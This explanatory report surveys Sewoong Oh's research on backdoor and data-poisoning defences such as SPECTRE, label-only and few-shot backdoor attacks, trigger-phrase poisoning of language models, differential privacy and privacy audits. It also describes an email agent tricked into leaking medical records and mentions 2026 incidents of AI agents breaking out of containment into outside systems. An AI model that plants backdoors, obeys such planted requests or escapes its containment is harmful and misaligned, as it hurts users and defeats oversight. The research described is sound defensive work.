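# Sewoong Oh's research and what it means for trustworthy and secure machine learning

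## What does Sewoong Oh work on, and which threats does it address?

Sewoong Oh is a professor in the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering at the University of Washington. He studies machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples. Much of his research is about what happens to a model when some of its training examples are false, what the trained model reveals about the people in them, and which examples are worth training on.

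Developers train large models on more text and images than any team could review. Much of this data comes from the open web, where anybody can publish, and some comes from customers or patients who never expected a stranger to see it. Oh and his co-authors mostly treat the resulting problems as statistics, privacy or computer security, and seldom as AI safety. The link to safety is largely an inference, but a straightforward one, because safety researchers also worry about tampering with training data and misuse of finished models.

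On his home page, Oh lists "private, secure, and robust machine learning and data-centric AI" among his interests. A "private" model does not expose the people in its training data, and a "robust" one withstands bad data and hostile inputs. "Data-centric" means improving a model by improving its data. The University of Washington's *CSE 493S/599 Staff Info*, for a spring 2026 course, describes his work slightly differently, as "safe, responsible, and data-centric AI".

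### Career and affiliations

Oh took his doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 2011, with a dissertation on matrix completion, the problem of filling in a large table from a few of its entries. A film site does this when it predicts how viewers would rate films they have not seen. He then spent time at MIT and taught at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2012 until he moved to the University of Washington in 2019. The publications in his curriculum vitae (Oh, 2022) show how he came to security. Early papers deal with getting correct answers from unreliable paid workers. From 2014 he published with his student Peter Kairouz and the engineer Pramod Viswanath on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a computation can reveal about one person. A paper on hiding who started a rumour in a network won a prize in 2015, and in 2021 he published work on hidden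 tampering with training data.

In March 2022 Oh became a staff research scientist at Google while keeping his university job. He had been a visiting scholar at Google in the summer of 2017. Several of his later papers on privacy have Google co-authors. He has also held roles in research institutes partly funded by the US National Science Foundation. The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) started in 2020 with a $20 million grant, of which $3.5 million went to the University of Washington. The AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION) started in 2023, and the AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists Oh's project there as "Intelligent Agents for Detection".

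Oh wrote some of his work on released models with people from Sentient, which his co-author Cheng (2025), in *OML*, calls a "Crypto-AI startup". Sentient plans to let the owners of openly available models track their use and charge for it, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such control is possible.

Methods reach industry from the university partly through former students. Kairouz works on privacy-preserving machine learning at Google, according to Google Research's *Peter Kairouz*. Thao Nguyen and Jonathan Hayase both finished their doctorates in 2026 and have gone to Anthropic. Hayase also has a professorship at the University of Texas at Austin.

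### Public statements

On 28 October 2026 the Allen School published an interview with Oh and Franziska Roesner, who co-directs the school's Security and Privacy Research Lab. In *Q&A*, White (2026) introduces Oh as a researcher on differential privacy and on secure and robust machine learning, and says both professors aim for a safer and more private future through technologies that serve people better. The interview is part of a series on the school's "grand challenges". It covers *Grand Challenge 6*, which is to anticipate and address security, privacy and safety problems as technologies spread through society. The school treats this as a task for law, policy and design as much as for engineering.

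Oh does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction risk or on government regulation of AI. Some of his colleagues and co-authors have commented on the wider debate, though he may not share their views. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, had broken into the systems of outside organisations. UW News asked five researchers at the university about these incidents in a *Q&A* (2026), including Roesner but not Oh. Roesner found the incidents somewhat alarming because she thought companies were running complex connected systems "without much in the way of standard safeguards and auditing", not because she feared a runaway AI. Two of Oh's co-authors, Eugene Bagdasarian and Giulia Fanti, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for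 better alignment (making models behave as people intend) and stronger containment.

Oh gives his view of alignment in *Training AI to be Loyal*, a white paper for Sentient. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) object that a few companies chose the data for today's models and that internal teams then shaped the models' values. They want communities to own, align and control models instead. To demonstrate this, they trained a model called Dobby to hold to personal freedom, libertarian values and a favourable view of cryptocurrency. Alignment in this sense means fidelity to the values of whichever group owns the model. This definition leaves open what should happen when those values are harmful, although the white paper lists safety among the goals of Dobby's training.

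### Where each threat enters

Suppose a company builds an email assistant. It gathers text from the web and a sample of its customers' messages, trains a model on both, publishes the model for others to run, and connects it to people's inboxes so it can act for them. Each step gives an attacker a different opportunity.

While the company is gathering data, it is vulnerable to *data poisoning*, in which someone places corrupted examples in the training set to change how the trained model behaves. If the company trains its spam filter on users' reports, a spammer can open a few hundred accounts and report his own adverts as wanted mail, and the resulting filter lets them through.

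That attack is crude, and the company would probably notice the adverts. A *backdoor* is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the *trigger*. Our attacker might add fraudulent messages to the training data that all contain the phrase "blue heron invoice" and are all labelled "safe". The model then catches ordinary fraud as well as before, but accepts nearly any message that contains the phrase. A tester could add the phrase to 1,000 fraudulent messages. If the model accepts 940 of them, the *attack success rate* is 94%. Accuracy on normal mail may stay at 99%, so the usual test before release would not reveal the backdoor.

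Oh and colleagues write that the most exciting property of AI training is its tolerance of many faulty data points, which comes from averaging over large numbers of examples. Averaging helps against scattered mistakes because they partly cancel out, but poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction. The white paper allows for this in its plans for community-built models, which are meant to be open to data suggestions from anyone but secure against backdoors. It proposes that participants put down a financial stake when they submit or filter data.

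A defender who suspects a backdoor can examine the model's *representation* of each message, a list of numbers, often thousands, that the network computes from the message. In a toy network with two numbers per message, genuine safe mail might cluster around (1, 0) and the poisoned messages around (1, 3), because the second number has come to represent the trigger phrase. The defender could then discard messages far from the average, but the poisoned messages also affect that average and any measure of what counts as far.

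*Robust statistics* provides methods for estimating averages and spreads correctly even when some of the data are corrupted. The simplest is the median. The ages 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 have a mean and a median of 32. If the last age is changed to 3,400, the mean jumps to about 705, but the median is still 32. The median is no longer enough when each data point is a long list of numbers. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can shift the median of each coordinate by roughly 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. But the distance between two points grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so across 10,000 coordinates these shifts add up to about 0.01 × 100, or one standard deviation. SPECTRE, a defence that Oh and colleagues published in 2021, uses robust estimates of spread to search for backdoors. A separate line of work, which includes the DataComp benchmark,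 concerns data curation, or how training data are chosen, filtered and mixed.

Training can lead to a second kind of harm, even without tampering, because models can memorise their training data. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, output a real person's name, email address and phone number when given a short, odd prompt. In our example, the customers' messages are at risk. Developers have tried many informal defences, but these are hard to judge. The speaker in RIKEN AIP's *Measuring AI Privacy Was Already Hard. Then Came Agents* (2026), a talk at a Japanese research centre, reported that typical evaluations can severely underestimate how much models leak from memorised samples.

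Differential privacy offers a guarantee in place of a test. Call the training procedure M and the dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset with one person's data removed or changed. Training involves chance, so M can produce different outputs from the same data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

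Having your data in the training set can multiply the probability of any outcome you fear, such as the model printing your phone number, by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. Because the bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, your data cannot make an outcome much less likely either. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. The multiplier is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which guarantees very little by itself.

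A survey with coin flips illustrates the inequality. A company asks customers whether they have ever fallen for a fraudulent email. Each customer secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A customer who was fooled says "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for one who wasn't. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. No single answer proves whether that customer was fooled, but the company can still estimate the overall rate. If 40% of answers are "yes", the true share is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%.

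Delta allows for rare failures, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each customer's complete record with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. With a million customers, it would expose about ten of them. Even when ε and δ are both small, they describe the procedure as designed, and the code may contain mistakes. Oh and his Google colleagues are therefore interested in privacy audits, which are experiments that attack a trained model to measure how much it leaks.

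Once the company publishes its model, it has a different problem, because others can copy or misuse it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), which Oh co-wrote, compares two ways of distributing AI. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can screen requests and block misuse, but its users have to hand over their data and cannot check what the model does. If the company instead lets people download the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, users gain privacy and independence, but the company loses direct control over later use, can no longer enforce safety limits, and has no dependable way to earn money. A competitor could rename the email assistant and sell it. Someone else could retrain it to write fraudulent mail, and Oh and colleagues concede that targeted retraining easily breaks a model's alignment. Model fingerprints are secret questions and answers that an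 owner trains into a model to recognise copies, so they address copying more directly than misuse.

The last threat arises when the assistant starts to act for people. It can now read a user's whole inbox, including a letter from the doctor. If a message that claims to come from a restaurant says the booking requires the guest's medical history, the assistant may send it, because it cannot reliably tell a legitimate request from a trick. This attack works without tampering with the training data or copying the model. AirGapAgent, a design by Oh and several co-authors, limits the damage by giving the agent only the data its task requires. Such a leak is a narrower danger than the break-ins of summer 2026, in which agents escaped the environments meant to contain them.

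### The question behind the separate projects

Most of these projects study how much a few training records can change a model, as in poisoning, or how much the model can reveal about them, as in memorisation. Differential privacy limits both, because a procedure that hardly responds to any one record can neither expose that record nor be controlled by it. With δ = 0, the inequality implies that altering k people's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). If ε is 0.1 and a bad behaviour would appear in 1% of training runs without an attack, an attacker who controls ten people's data can raise that to at most 2.7%. With a hundred people's data, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Protection against a few hundred poisoned records therefore requires other methods, which is one reason Oh and his co-authors have studied robust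 statistics alongside privacy, including in a 2021 paper that sought both properties at once when estimating averages.

Fingerprinting fits the question too. The owner plants a comparatively small number of examples that change the model in a way only the owner knows how to look for, much as an attacker does with a backdoor. The work on agents fits it least well, because the model receives the sensitive records after training, during a task, so limiting what it memorises in training does not protect them.

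## Can harmful data be found and kept out of a training set?

Anyone who trains a model on data from strangers can look for harmful examples and remove them, or select data so strictly that few get in. Oh has worked on both approaches. SPECTRE, the 2021 defence against backdoors, takes the first.

### How SPECTRE finds poisoned images

Researchers often test such defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker copies some pictures of trucks, changes one pixel in each copy as a trigger, and adds the copies to the training set with the label "deer". With 250 of these copies added, the network classifies 89% of truck pictures with the trigger as deer.

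SPECTRE improves on a method from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). Photographs of deer vary so much that an odd pixel is hard to detect in the raw data. It stands out more in a trained network's representations, because training strengthens any signal that predicts the label, as the pixel does here. The defender therefore trains a network on the suspect data, collects its representations of every image labelled "deer", and computes the direction in which they vary most. Images far out in that direction get a high score. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

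This works if the poison causes most of the variation, but often something else does. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, x and y. Among genuine deer, x has a variance of 100, perhaps because it reflects the lighting, and y has a variance of 1. Poisoned images make up 5% of the total and differ only in that their y is higher by 5. They raise the variance of y to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or 2.19. The direction of greatest variation is still x, and poisoned and genuine images look alike along x, so the defender would discard brightly lit deer.

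Tran and colleagues prove that their method succeeds when the squared distance between the average genuine image and the average poisoned one is at least 6σ²/p, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and p is the poisoned share. In the example, this threshold is 6 × 100 / 0.05 = 12,000, so the averages would have to be about 110 apart for the proof to apply, but they are 5 apart.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the data before looking for outliers. If the defender divides each number by its standard deviation among genuine images, the variance of x becomes 1 and that of y stays at 2.19, so y, the number the poison shifts, now has the larger variance. If the genuine and poisoned images each follow a bell curve, a cut halfway between them, at y = 2.5, sorts more than 99% of the images correctly. But the defender doesn't know which images are genuine. Over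 the whole contaminated set, the variances are 100 and 2.19, and rescaling by those makes both equal to 1, which removes the difference the defender was looking for.

SPECTRE therefore needs a robust estimate of the clean data's average and covariance (how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together). An existing algorithm provides this if the clean data follow a bell curve and there are enough samples, but there are usually too few. In the CIFAR-10 tests, each representation has 4,096 numbers, so the covariance has more than eight million distinct entries to estimate from only 5,000 images per class.

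For this reason, SPECTRE first compresses the representations to a small number of directions. If it keeps too few, it may lose the one that separates the poison, and if it keeps too many, the estimate becomes unreliable. With 20 directions, it removed none of the poison in its worst test, and with 100 it removed 4% in its worst test. The full method tries different numbers of directions and picks the one that makes the outliers stand out most. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% at worst. The same comparison also identifies the class the attacker targeted, and it did so correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

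After rescaling, each image needs an outlier score. Hayase and colleagues use "quantum entropy" scoring, named after a term in the optimisation problem behind it (no quantum computer is involved). For an image with the rescaled representation h, the score is

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance of all the rescaled data, ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance in any direction, and I is the covariance that clean data alone would have. Q gives more weight to directions with surplus variance, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights. All the experiments used α = 4. With that value, x in the example has no surplus variance and gets a weight of 1, while y gets e⁴, or about 55. A poisoned image with y = 5 then scores about 25, and a genuine image three standard deviations from the mean along x scores 0.16. An infinite α would count only the direction with the most variance. In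 one test with 500 poisoned images, that setting left 118 of them in the data, while α = 4 left none.

Finally, the defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. SPECTRE requires an estimate of how many images are poisoned and removes one and a half times that number, so it also removes some genuine images. The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with no defence and after each of the two defences.

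| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed around 93%. With 125 images poisoned by the one-pixel attack, the older method made things worse because it removed genuine deer images and kept the poisoned ones. The three-pixel attack is harder for the older method to handle because it spreads the evidence over several directions. The attacker puts a different pixel in each third of the poisoned images and combines all three only when using the backdoor.

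Much of SPECTRE's gain comes from the robust estimate. In a test with two stripe patterns and 125 poisoned images, rescaling by the robust covariance removed 124 of them, while the ordinary covariance removed none. The ordinary covariance did nearly as well as the robust one when the poisoned pictures really did show deer and the trigger was a patch in the corners.

### Attacks with fewer examples, or with labels alone

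Oh's group also designs attacks, with the stated aim of encouraging better defences. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) examines how few poisoned images an attacker needs. The attacker knows the training data and the type of network and can add images, but does not control the training. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only trucks and deer, 30 specially designed images gave an attack success rate of 90.7%. Thirty ordinary poisoned images gave 49.6%, and 300 gave 89.3%. In a separate test, success fell from 96.3% to 73.4% when the attacker knew only a quarter of the data, so keeping the data secret helps only somewhat. Hayase and Oh conclude that having a large majority of honest contributors gives a false sense of safety.

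The other attack changes only the labels. Many developers pay strangers online to label pictures, so a backdoor can get in even when the developer has chosen the pictures carefully. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, changed 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels (2%) and reached a success rate of 99.4%, although no training image contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The choice of labels matters a great deal, since relabelling 1,000 random trucks as deer succeeded only 16% of the time. The attack was also weak when the trigger was only a few pixels (21%) and when the attacker had seen only a fifth of the training data (16%).

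A variant of this attack gets past a supposed safeguard, knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers to clean images. An ordinary backdoor hardly survives distillation. In one case, the trigger worked 99.9% of the time on the teacher and 0.2% of the time on its student. Jha and colleagues designed answers that passed the backdoor on to the student, with success of up to 98.7% on the same type of network. A company that trains on the outputs of somebody else's model therefore can't rely on clean inputs to protect it.

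SPECTRE was "quite effective" against the label-only attack, while two older defences failed on two of the three triggers. This is encouraging, but the attack wasn't designed to evade SPECTRE, and Jha and colleagues suggest looking for one that does as a good direction for research.

SPECTRE also works less well when training never stops. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data, some poisoned contributions get past the filter in every round, and the model eventually learns the backdoor. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, which Oh co-wrote, adds a second model that trains only briefly on filtered contributions. This cut attack success by 95–99% on a dataset of handwritten characters.

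### How the defence has held up

Outside researchers have tested SPECTRE in at least one difficult setting. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied services that compress a large dataset into a tiny artificial one, for example 50,000 photographs into 100 synthetic images. The attacker runs the service and inserts a trigger into the compressed dataset. SPECTRE's accuracy at identifying the poisoned images ranged from 20% to 100% across 16 combinations of dataset, network and compression method. In half of them, it was 50% or lower, no better than chance.

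The test conditions were far from those SPECTRE was designed for. Liu and colleagues gave it equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, but robust statistics needs a clean majority, because with an even split there is no statistical way to tell which half is poisoned. There were also too few images for reliable estimates. The result is still useful to buyers of compressed data, who may face exactly this situation, but it is little evidence against using SPECTRE to filter large datasets with a small share of poison.

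More broadly, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) criticise how the field tests its defences. In *SoK*, they reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% relied on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. Only 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which spectral signatures often preserved ordinary accuracy but left the backdoor working. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average attack success rate after this defence was 41% when 0.5% of the data were poisoned and 95% when 20% were.

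Abad and colleagues did not rerun SPECTRE, so these figures don't measure its performance. They also kept every defence at its default settings, which they acknowledge may understate how well some can work. The criticism of easy datasets still applies to SPECTRE, because its main results come from CIFAR-10. The near-zero attack success rates in the table are good evidence that the method works on that dataset, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a large collection of varied images.

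More recent work deals with larger models and often cites SPECTRE without running it. One example, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), filters pairs of images and captions before training. Its premise is that an attacker can disguise each poisoned example but still needs them all to push the model in the same direction, which tends to leave patterns across the dataset, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated pictures. Unlike SPECTRE, TraceGuard doesn't need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. Across 19 attacks, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones.

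Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from one text-based attack, but the attack still worked 94% of the time after retraining. With another attack, it missed the poison at every poisoning rate tested below 5%. It also discards clean data. When tested on poison-free datasets, it removed 5–10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixed one.

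### Poison in language-model data

The low-rate failures are a concern for language models because their training sets are so large that any one attacker's share is tiny. In a study reported in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This contradicted the common assumption that poisoning a larger model takes proportionally more poisoned documents. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents.

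Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and the experiments don't show whether 250 documents could plant something more dangerous or affect a much larger model. But the finding means an attacker could plant a behaviour by publishing 250 pages, which is easy, instead of having to control 1% of the web, which is impossible for nearly anyone. Oh was not one of the researchers, and they did not test SPECTRE, but his work addresses the same problem. The few-shot attack on image classifiers had already suggested that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough.

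SPECTRE would be hard to apply to language models. It examines one class at a time, and ordinary text has no classes. It also requires two complete training runs, one to obtain the representations and another after the clean-up, which would be very expensive for a leading language model. Its guarantee is also weak when the poisoned share is small. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and the defender has rescaled the clean data perfectly, so that σ² is 1. The condition from Tran and colleagues then requires a separation of √(6 / 0.0000025), or about 1,550 standard deviations, compared with 11 at a poisoned share of 5%. A filter can succeed at a much smaller separation, as it did in the two-number example with a separation of 5, but the guarantee is of no practical use at this scale.

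### Choosing the data in the first place

Curation instead means choosing which data to let in. Developers long found it hard to compare curation methods because each team changed its data, model and training method together. DataComp, which Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023 with Oh and Hayase among the co-authors, is a contest to choose the best data rather than build the best model. Every team gets the same pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web and the same training code, and chooses only which pairs to keep, so any difference between the finished models must come from the data.

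The best filtered dataset in the original paper had about 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on it recognised 79.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, without any training for that test. That was 3.7 percentage points better than OpenAI's comparable CLIP model, for the same amount of computation. DataComp-LM (2024), which Oh also co-authored, applies the idea to language models, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its most useful filter was a simple classifier, trained to tell clear explanations and answers from ordinary web text, that kept roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the text. DataComp-VLM (2026) extends the series to vision-language models, which take in both images and text.

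These filters select for accuracy, so there is little reason to expect them to stop a careful attacker. A common image filter measures how well the caption matches the picture. Li and colleagues tested one such filter and found that it removed 37% of the poisoned pairs on average, ranging from all of them in one attack to none in two others, where the captions suited their pictures. It removed under 5% of the clean data. DataComp's selection was far stricter and might have caught more, but a stricter threshold doesn't help much when poisoned pairs score as well as clean ones. The same applies to text, since an attacker can write a clear explanation and put a trigger in it.

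Dangerous knowledge passes through quality filters even more easily, because a good virology paper is also high-quality text. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), tests a filter built to remove such knowledge. It is directly linked to Oh's work because most of the training text was a version of the DataComp-LM corpus with duplicates removed. That text had already passed a quality filter but still contained hazardous biology. The researchers removed documents on the subject and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest.

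The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text meant to restore that knowledge. This resistance matters for downloadable models because their ordinary safety training is much easier to undo. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search engine would need other protection. The method also requires knowing in advance which subject to remove, and a defender against backdoors doesn't have that information.

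Outsiders can't check any of this if a company keeps its training data secret, as most leading ones do. But companies often publish their tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Oh and three colleagues use it to recover some information about the data. A common type of tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair, so the order of the joins records which pairs were most common in the data.

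Suppose pair A occurs 6 times per thousand characters in English and once in computer code, while pair B occurs twice in English and 5 times in code. If the tokenizer joined A before B, then A was at least as common as B in its training data. Where e is the share of English, this means 6e + (1 − e) must be at least 2e + 5(1 − e), so English made up at least half of the data. Each of the thousands of joins adds another such inequality, and together they narrow the range of possible mixtures. By this method, 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. However, a company may train its tokenizer and its model on different mixtures, and the method estimates only broad categories, so it could not reveal 250 poisoned documents.

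## What does a privacy guarantee promise, and how can it be checked?

Unlike a tokenizer, which reveals only broad facts about a training set, a finished model can reveal whether a particular record was in it. That information alone can do harm. For example, if a hospital trains a model on letters from its cancer patients, anyone who learns that a letter was in the data also learns that its author had cancer. Differential privacy limits how reliably an outsider can tell whether a record was in the training set.

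### Privacy as a guessing game

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the letter and of the model, and guesses whether the letter was in the training data. His false positive rate, α, is how often he says "yes" when the letter was absent. His false negative rate, β, is how often he says "no" when it was present. Let S be the set of models that would make him say "yes". Training produces a model in S with probability 1 − β if the letter was in the data and α if it wasn't. The definition of differential privacy then requires 1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ, or

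e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ

The same inequality holds with α and β exchanged, because the definition covers the comparison in both directions.

If δ is practically zero, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can recognise at most 2.7% of the training records when ε = 1, 55% when ε = 4 and 99.97% when ε = 8. The coin-flip survey, with ε = ln 3, exactly reaches its limit. Taking each answer at face value gives false positive and false negative rates of 1/4 each, and 3 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

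The statisticians Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou published this interpretation in 2010 for the case δ = 0. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath extended it to any δ in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). They also proved the converse, that a procedure is differentially private if it satisfies both inequalities against every possible attack. They then used the guessing game to determine how much privacy is lost when a developer uses the same data repeatedly.

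### What repeated use costs

Training uses the same data again and again. The standard method for private training, DP-SGD, picks a random batch of examples at each step and computes each example's gradient, the change to the model that would improve its fit to that example. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise to the sum. Each step leaks a little information about the examples in its batch, and a training run can have thousands of steps.

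Consider 100 steps, each with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Simple addition gives a total of ε = 10. This is pessimistic, because the noise would have to favour the attacker at every step, and in reality some steps mislead him. If the developer accepts a total δ of 10^-5 to cover very unlucky runs, an "advanced" bound by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan from 2010 gives, for k steps,

kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) = 1.05 + 4.80 = 5.85

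Kairouz and colleagues divide the first term by e^ε + 1, which lowers the total to 5.30. This formula simplifies their main theorem, which is harder to evaluate but gives a lower total of about 4.4. One record can change the odds by a factor of up to e raised to the total, so this limit falls from about 350 under the older bound to about 80 under the main theorem.

The proof uses a simple worst-case procedure, much like the coin-flip survey, that gives the attacker the best possible combinations of α and β for any given ε and δ. He could imitate the output of any other procedure with the same ε and δ by scrambling the output of this one. So at worst, 100 steps give him 100 noisy answers to the same question, and the total leak can be calculated by counting coin flips. Because this worst case can occur, nobody can improve the theorem while knowing only the ε and δ of each step. *Concurrent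 Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) credits Murtagh and Vadhan with extending the optimal result to steps of unequal strength.

Developers usually know more than that, however, including how they choose the batches and that the noise follows a bell curve. Later accounting methods use this information. One of them, Gaussian differential privacy, replaces ε and δ with a single number, μ. The attacker's task must be at least as hard as telling whether a number was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A hundred steps with μ = 0.1 each combine to give μ = 0.1 × √100 = 1. At δ = 10^-5 this corresponds to ε of about 4.4, nearly the same as the exact theorem gives for the earlier example, because the sum of many small coin flips approaches a bell curve.

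Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) prefer μ in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* because it often describes modern training more accurately. Such methods have largely replaced the composition theorem for calculating the privacy loss of a training run. Researchers still use the guessing game behind the theorem, especially to test whether a guarantee is true.

### Turning the guarantee into a test

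With the inequality turned round, an attack becomes a measurement:

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − β) / α)

If an attacker has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 50%, and δ is close to zero, then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. In a classic privacy audit, the auditor writes an artificial record, called a canary, and trains perhaps 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without. Suppose the attack wrongly detects the canary in 10 of the models trained without it and misses it in 500 of the models trained with it. The measured rates are 1% and 50%, but the true rates could plausibly be 1.8% and 53%, so the auditor can claim only ε ≥ 3.2 with 95% confidence. That would still disprove a developer's claim that ε = 2.

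False privacy guarantees are fairly common. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) cites several published algorithms whose inventors had miscalculated the guarantee. Code can be wrong too, and *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) explains why programmers seldom notice. A privacy bug doesn't crash the training, and it often makes the model more accurate, because the model learns more from each record than it should. A common shortcut is to shuffle the data and read it in order. This hardly affects accuracy, but it invalidates the guarantee because the proof assumes that the examples for each batch are chosen independently at random.

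An audit can't prove that a guarantee is sound, because a better attack or canary might reveal more. Mitchell and colleagues found an example when they had a language model write canaries at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its text more unusual. In some privately trained models, these canaries leaked when every older type of canary showed no significant leak, so an auditor with only the older types would have passed those models.

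### Fewer models per audit

Training thousands of models is practical only when they are small. Putting many canaries into each training set would reduce the number of models needed, but the auditor would have to find a far larger leak to prove a violation. If one training set contains K canaries and the other contains none, they differ by K records, and the guarantee allows a leak of up to Kε between them.

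Pillutla, Oh and colleagues avoid this by comparing models trained with K canaries to models trained with K − 1. They draw all the canaries at random from the same source, so the canaries are interchangeable. A model trained with K canaries then provides K tests for false negatives. A model trained with K − 1 can provide many tests for false positives, because the auditor can check it for fresh canaries that weren't in its training data. The tests on one model aren't fully independent, so the method measures how correlated they are and widens the margin of error to match.

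On a simple sum with added noise, this method established ε ≥ 0.85 with 4,096 runs, while using a single canary required 65,536. For small classifiers of clothing pictures and shopping records, using 16 canaries per model cut the number of models needed by an average factor of 2.3 or 3.0, depending on the type of canary, so an audit that needed 1,000 models might still need 300 or 400. Adding canaries eventually stops helping, because each one adds noise that hides the others.

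*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one training run. Federated training can take weeks, so repeating it for an audit is rarely practical. The auditor adds canary devices, each of which always sends the shared model an update in its own random direction. In a model with millions of parameters, any two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between the finished model and the direction of a canary that took no part is therefore close to zero, with a spread that the auditor can calculate without an experiment. If the canaries that did take part have noticeably higher cosines, the model has memorised them. The auditor fits a bell curve to those cosines and computes ε from the gap between that curve and the one expected for canaries that took no part.

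The main test used 341,000 real participants and a model with 4.1 million parameters that predicts the next word. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Proven ε | Estimate when the attacker sees every update | Estimate when he sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (no noise) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
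| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

The proof assumes an attacker who watches the whole training process. If the developer releases only the final model, this attack learns much less, which fits practitioners' experience that a little noise prevents most memorisation. But one estimate, 382, is above the proven maximum of 300, so the estimates are not strict lower bounds. Andrew and colleagues stress that they are not formal worst-case bounds either; a low value means only that this attack fails.

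Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, obtained a formal lower bound on ε from a single run. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train once, and then guess the coin flips, skipping the canaries they are unsure about. With δ = 0, the expected share of correct guesses is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. Their proof, which uses a result from Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, shows that many independent coin flips in one run are nearly as good as many runs. By their formula, 95 correct guesses out of 100 would establish ε ≥ 1.6, and 950 out of 1,000 would establish ε ≥ 2.3. On CIFAR-10, with access to every training step, they measured ε ≥ 1.8 for a model with a proven ε of at most 4.

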